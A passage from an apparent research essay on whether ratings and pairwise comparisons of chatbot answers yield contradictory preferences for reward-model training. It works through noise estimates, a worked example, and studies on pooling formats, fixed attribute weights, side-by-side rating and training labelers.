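6. Test whether the contradictions lean in the predicted direction by more than noise allows.
7. Train one reward model on each format and compare the answers they select.

The first step needs a measure of each attribute that doesn't depend on the ratings or comparisons under test. A fact-checker can count errors, and a program can count words. Labelers can also record attributes directly. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with how AI agents handle private information, labelers compared two responses and marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. Pairs in which one response leaks and the other omits would suit this check well, but someone would also have to collect ratings. The pairs without a tradeoff serve as a control, since contradictions there must come from noise or confusion.

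Half the judges should start with ratings and half with comparisons. Otherwise a change over time can look like an effect of the format. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where translators scored single translations in 2023 and did both side-by-side tasks in 2024. Existing data may allow a less expensive first check. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected pairwise preferences and 25 ratings for each of 15 answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Researchers could use those data to find reversals if the same people gave both kinds of judgment.

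*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good design for the repeats. Labelers rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. They also rated pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is impressive, but a one-point change can reverse the order of two answers.

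Estimating the error rate precisely takes many repeated comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% agreement between repeated verdicts. If verdicts change at random and every change counts as an error, the disagreement rate is 2p(1−p), where p is the error rate, so p is about 20%. But that study had only 75 repeated comparisons, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 31%. With 600 repeats, the range would be about 17% to 23%. Smaller sets are still worth collecting, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue in reply to the objection that validity checks cost too much.

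The format can also change how often judges call a tie. For Chinese-to-English translations, Song and colleagues found ties in 7% of pairs when translators scored each translation separately and in 19% when they chose the better one. A report on reversals should therefore give the number of ties in each format and the number of pairs with a winner in both.

### A worked example

Suppose labelers judge 800 pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more detailed. The developer predicts that accuracy will count for more in comparisons. After setting aside 200 pairs that tied in at least one format, the developer has these results:

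| | Accurate answer rated higher | Detailed answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the accurate answer | 222 | 150 |
| Chose the detailed answer | 30 | 198 |

The formats contradict each other on 180 of the 600 pairs, or 30%. Of these, 150 go in the predicted direction and 30 go the other way.

When the labelers repeated some of the pairs, they changed 18% of their choices, and the order of their ratings changed 32% of the time. These figures imply error rates of 10% for choices and 20% for ratings. If the labelers had one stable preference, the formats would contradict each other whenever exactly one of them was wrong:

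0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

The observed 30% is only slightly higher. If the true error rate for ratings were 25%, the expected total from noise alone would be 30%. The total is therefore weak evidence about whether the labelers reversed their preferences.

The direction of the contradictions is more informative. Under the two-error formula, the gap between the rates of the two kinds of contradiction can't exceed the difference between the error rates, which is 10 percentage points. The actual gap is 20 points (25% − 5%), with a standard error of about 2 points if the pairs are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

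Noise can produce the full 10-point gap only if labelers truly prefer the accurate answer in every pair. These labelers chose it 62% of the time. With a 10% error rate, that implies that they truly prefer it in about 65% of pairs, so noise would produce a gap of only 3 points.

This conclusion assumes that labelers' preferences stay the same between sessions, that their errors are independent, and that dropping the ties didn't leave an unusual set of pairs. It also assumes that error rates don't depend on which answer a labeler prefers. This last assumption is the most likely to cause problems. Suppose labelers prefer the accurate answer in half the pairs, and on those pairs they never choose wrongly but put the ratings in the wrong order 30% of the time. On the other half, they make errors in 20% of choices and 10% of ratings. The average error rates are still 10% for choices and 20% for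 ratings, but noise alone now produces the whole 20-point gap.

A developer can check for this by calculating repeat rates separately for pairs the accurate answer usually wins and pairs it usually loses.

### What the reward models select

The 30% figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because the developer picked these pairs for their conflicts. A real reversal might hardly matter if few pairs in the dataset involve the same tradeoff, so the last step measures its practical effect.

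A developer can train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers, then use each to pick the best of, say, 16 new answers to each of 500 prompts. Suppose the two models pick different answers for 40% of the prompts. Two models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points will also disagree sometimes. If those two disagree on 30% of the prompts, the format probably explains only part of the 40%.

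The developer should also check what kinds of answers each model picks. In this example, the reversal would lead the model trained on ratings to pick answers with more detail and more mistakes. If people then judge which picks are better, they should use both formats, because the judging format affected the result in Bansal and colleagues' study.

### Which answer the reward should follow

Slovic's work suggests that neither format is inherently more correct. Slovic compares measuring preferences to weighing objects. A pan balance and a sliding scale rank two objects the same way because each object has a weight, but methods of measuring preferences often disagree. In one problem, 67% of people chose a highway safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their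 answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. This 63-point difference exceeds the 50 points that symmetric noise can produce, even in a group with differing preferences.

If people form their preferences while answering, there may be no earlier ranking for either format to reveal. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design such surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects." For a reward model, that would mean deciding openly which qualities matter and designing the labeling task so that labelers consider them properly. Some methods are still better than others, and Slovic wants the process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness.

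A second position is that a stable preference lies beneath both formats. The formats can give different results even if the preference is stable, just as two bathroom scales can give different readings for the same person. O'Donoghue and colleagues found most of the older experiments consistent with stable preferences. On this view, developers should pool data from both formats and give more weight to the more reliable one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach to disagreement between labelers. It assumes that each comparison has a true preference, then alternates between estimating those preferences and estimating how reliable each labeler is.

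In the worked example, pooling favors the comparisons. If either answer is equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the comparison is right when the formats conflict are:

(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.80) = 2.25

The comparison is therefore right about 69% of the time, provided the errors are random. But a judge who always picks the longer answer will give the same verdict every time, so an error model based on repeats would treat that judge as perfectly reliable. A richer model could include a bias for each format. The judgments alone would still show only that accuracy counts for more in comparisons than in ratings, not whether comparisons overweight it or ratings underweight it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some responses reflect no preference, and developers should exclude or downweight those rather than treat them as noisy measurements.

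The third position is that the choice should rest on something other than the labelers' opinions. Economists who study stated values call this criterion validity, and test it by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Alexander and Kling stress that coherent answers can still be wrong. The two newest models in their water-quality study passed every test of theoretical coherence that could be scored, yet at a household income of $75,000 their values averaged about four and six times the estimates from people. For chatbot answers, a developer could run the code, check the facts, or ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. Developers need an outside check like these to find cases where both formats favor the wrong answer.

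An outside check isn't always available, though. A fact-check can't settle which of two condolence letters is better. Later satisfaction is also a rating of a single answer, and a user who never discovers a mistake may be satisfied. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided a set of human preferences into objective and potentially controversial ones. Labels from a process combining models and people matched the original labels on 87% of the objective preferences and 77% of the others. The paper describes some preferences as inherently ill-defined. Outside checks are probably easiest to find for the objective preferences, where labels already agree most.

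A developer can adopt different positions for different parts of the dataset. Where an outside check exists, the developer should usually rely on it. Pooling makes sense when contradictions fade as judges repeat their answers. When a contradiction persists and no outside check exists, Slovic's position is the most convincing, and the developer should treat the decision as a choice of values and document it.

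### Scoring attributes separately

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended that people judge each attribute separately and combine the scores with explicit weights. In the earlier two-answer example, answer A scores higher if the developer fixes the weights at 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for detail. With the weights fixed, labelers can no longer cause a reversal by changing them.

The attribute scores can still depend on the format, since a labeler may notice a mistake only after seeing another answer. Song and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because their translators marked errors and a fixed formula turned the errors into scores. These figures show how well the translators agreed with each other about which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

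| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, scoring the errors with fixed weights did no better than asking translators to choose between two translations side by side. Marking errors side by side did best, but Song and colleagues caution that neither side-by-side task significantly increased agreement among these experts. Simple choices cost an estimated one-third less than marking errors in single translations.

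A developer who uses fixed weights has to decide where to get them, and if labelers supply them, the weights may depend on how the developer asks. A weighted sum also needs a separate rule for dangerous mistakes, such as a maximum total score for any answer that contains one.

### Rating answers side by side

Showing labelers both answers while they rate removes one difference between the formats. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper about a model that isolates sounds in recordings, reports that rating recordings side by side instead of singly narrowed the margin of error on differences between models by up to about 20%. The developers estimate that this would cut the cost of reaching a given precision by about 30%. Listeners also agreed more when they were asked which recording was better as well as rating both. But rating and comparing took two minutes per item, while comparing alone took one.

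The scores also fell when a recording appeared beside a better one. This is a problem for regression, which treats each rating as if it depended only on the answer. Using the same reference answer for every rating of a prompt would help.

Side-by-side rating may also make raters more consistent on translations they don't see together. In the study by Song and colleagues, the rate at which translators consistently marked errors shared by such translations rose from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Practice with pairs may have sharpened their standards, although the year between the tasks could also have contributed.

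Closer agreement between ratings and comparisons isn't always an improvement. If a confident tone sways judges when they compare two answers, it may also sway them when they rate those answers together. The reversal would then disappear because both formats had the same bias.

### Matching the format to the use

Best-of-n selection favors comparisons because it depends on ordering the answers to one prompt correctly. Ratings are more suitable for filtering a dataset by quality, since the filter requires a score with a fixed meaning.

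The study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues supports this division. On a measure where 1 means all the experts ranked the paintings identically, comparisons scored 0.80 and ratings 0.70. Comparisons scored higher in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each format. But comparisons alone couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best portrait, or whether either deserved a 5. The ratings that experts agreed on most provided a common scale for those judgments.

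Agreement doesn't prove that the shared order is right. A developer also has to consider how people will use the answers. Users usually see one answer at a time, so separate ratings may better predict their immediate reactions. That is a good reason to use ratings for tone or readability, but not for accuracy, because a mistake users don't notice can still hurt them.

### Modeling the format

A developer who wants to keep both kinds of data can tell the reward model which format produced each label. A simple version gives each answer a common score plus an adjustment:

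score in a format = common score + adjustment for that format

In the two-answer example, the model could learn to give accuracy more weight in comparisons than in ratings, instead of averaging the two sets of labels. This would preserve the disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide which score to use. For instance, setting the adjustment for comparisons to zero makes the common score equal to the comparison score.

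Many combined models rely on an unstated answer to this question. Zhao and colleagues took the order mainly from comparisons and used ratings to place the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Two ways of fitting the data agreed on the winner in 98.5% of pairs, so the result doesn't depend much on the fitting method. But both methods used the same comparisons and ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that comparisons should set the order.

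In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can learn from judgments of both outcomes and decisions if it is given the question each person answered. This is a reason to keep the two kinds of judgment separate, since someone judging outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, even if they would call buying the ticket a mistake when judging the decision. The researchers propose this as future work and haven't tested it.

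### Training labelers through the interface

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to adapt the labelers to the reward model, rather than the reverse. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins and reaching a destination. They then watched pairs of short drives and said which one they preferred.

The researchers wanted people to use one of two rules. The first is to choose the drive that has earned more points so far. The second is to choose the drive that showed better decisions, which in this game means the one that could still lead to the higher final score. A drive that detours for a coin can be better under the first rule and worse under the second.

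They tried showing people the relevant number for each drive, teaching them the rule, and changing only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second. The table gives the share of preferences that matched each rule:

| Method | Points so far: control | Points so far: influenced | Better decisions: control | Better decisions: influenced |
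|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then use a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the number works only when the researcher already knows the true reward, so it isn't practical for real data collection. Teaching moved people toward both rules in the original game, but only toward the simpler one in a new game. People who had learned the other rule found it harder to concentrate in the new game, which may explain why the teaching didn't work for them there. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed that rule fairly often.

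Changing the question is the easiest method, but its effect is the least predictable. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct people toward expected results. The question instead moved them significantly toward judging the quality of decisions.

The influenced preferences usually trained better reward models. The clearest exception was the group that learned the points-so-far rule in the original game, whose preferences trained a worse model. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The main tests treated several hundred preferences from these few people as independent, so the significance levels probably overstate the certainty.

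These rules don't transfer directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the rules. The study also collected no ratings, so it doesn't show that training labelers prevents reversals. A direct test would teach one group of labelers that accuracy comes first, leave another group untrained, and run the reversal check on both.

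### Whether training changes the preference

One objection is that this kind of training teaches labelers what to prefer. If a developer tells labelers to put accuracy first, the data will partly reflect the developer's rule, and high agreement may show only that labelers can follow instructions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are trying to change only how people turn their values into a choice between two drives, not the values themselves. Every participant learned the same point system, and the researchers excluded those who failed a test of it. They also argue that the interface always has some influence. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to pick their own rule, and the researchers cite studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system. A developer who influences labelers on purpose can at least document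 the influence and test its effects.

The reply is convincing for the game, where the researchers set the points. With chatbot answers, nobody has a separate record of what labelers value, so it is much harder to show that training did not change those values. The study's survey also gives some cause for concern. Participants who learned the points-so-far rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who learned the other rule, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. In the new game, people followed the points-so-far rule 86% of the time but rated their agreement at only 4.8.

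People will evidently apply a rule that they only partly accept, and developers can't tell from the labels whether they agree with it. Developers who train labelers should therefore ask them whether they agree with the rule, and keep an untrained group for comparison. If trained labelers often think the rule they follow gives the wrong answer, the developer should reconsider it before training a reward model on their choices.
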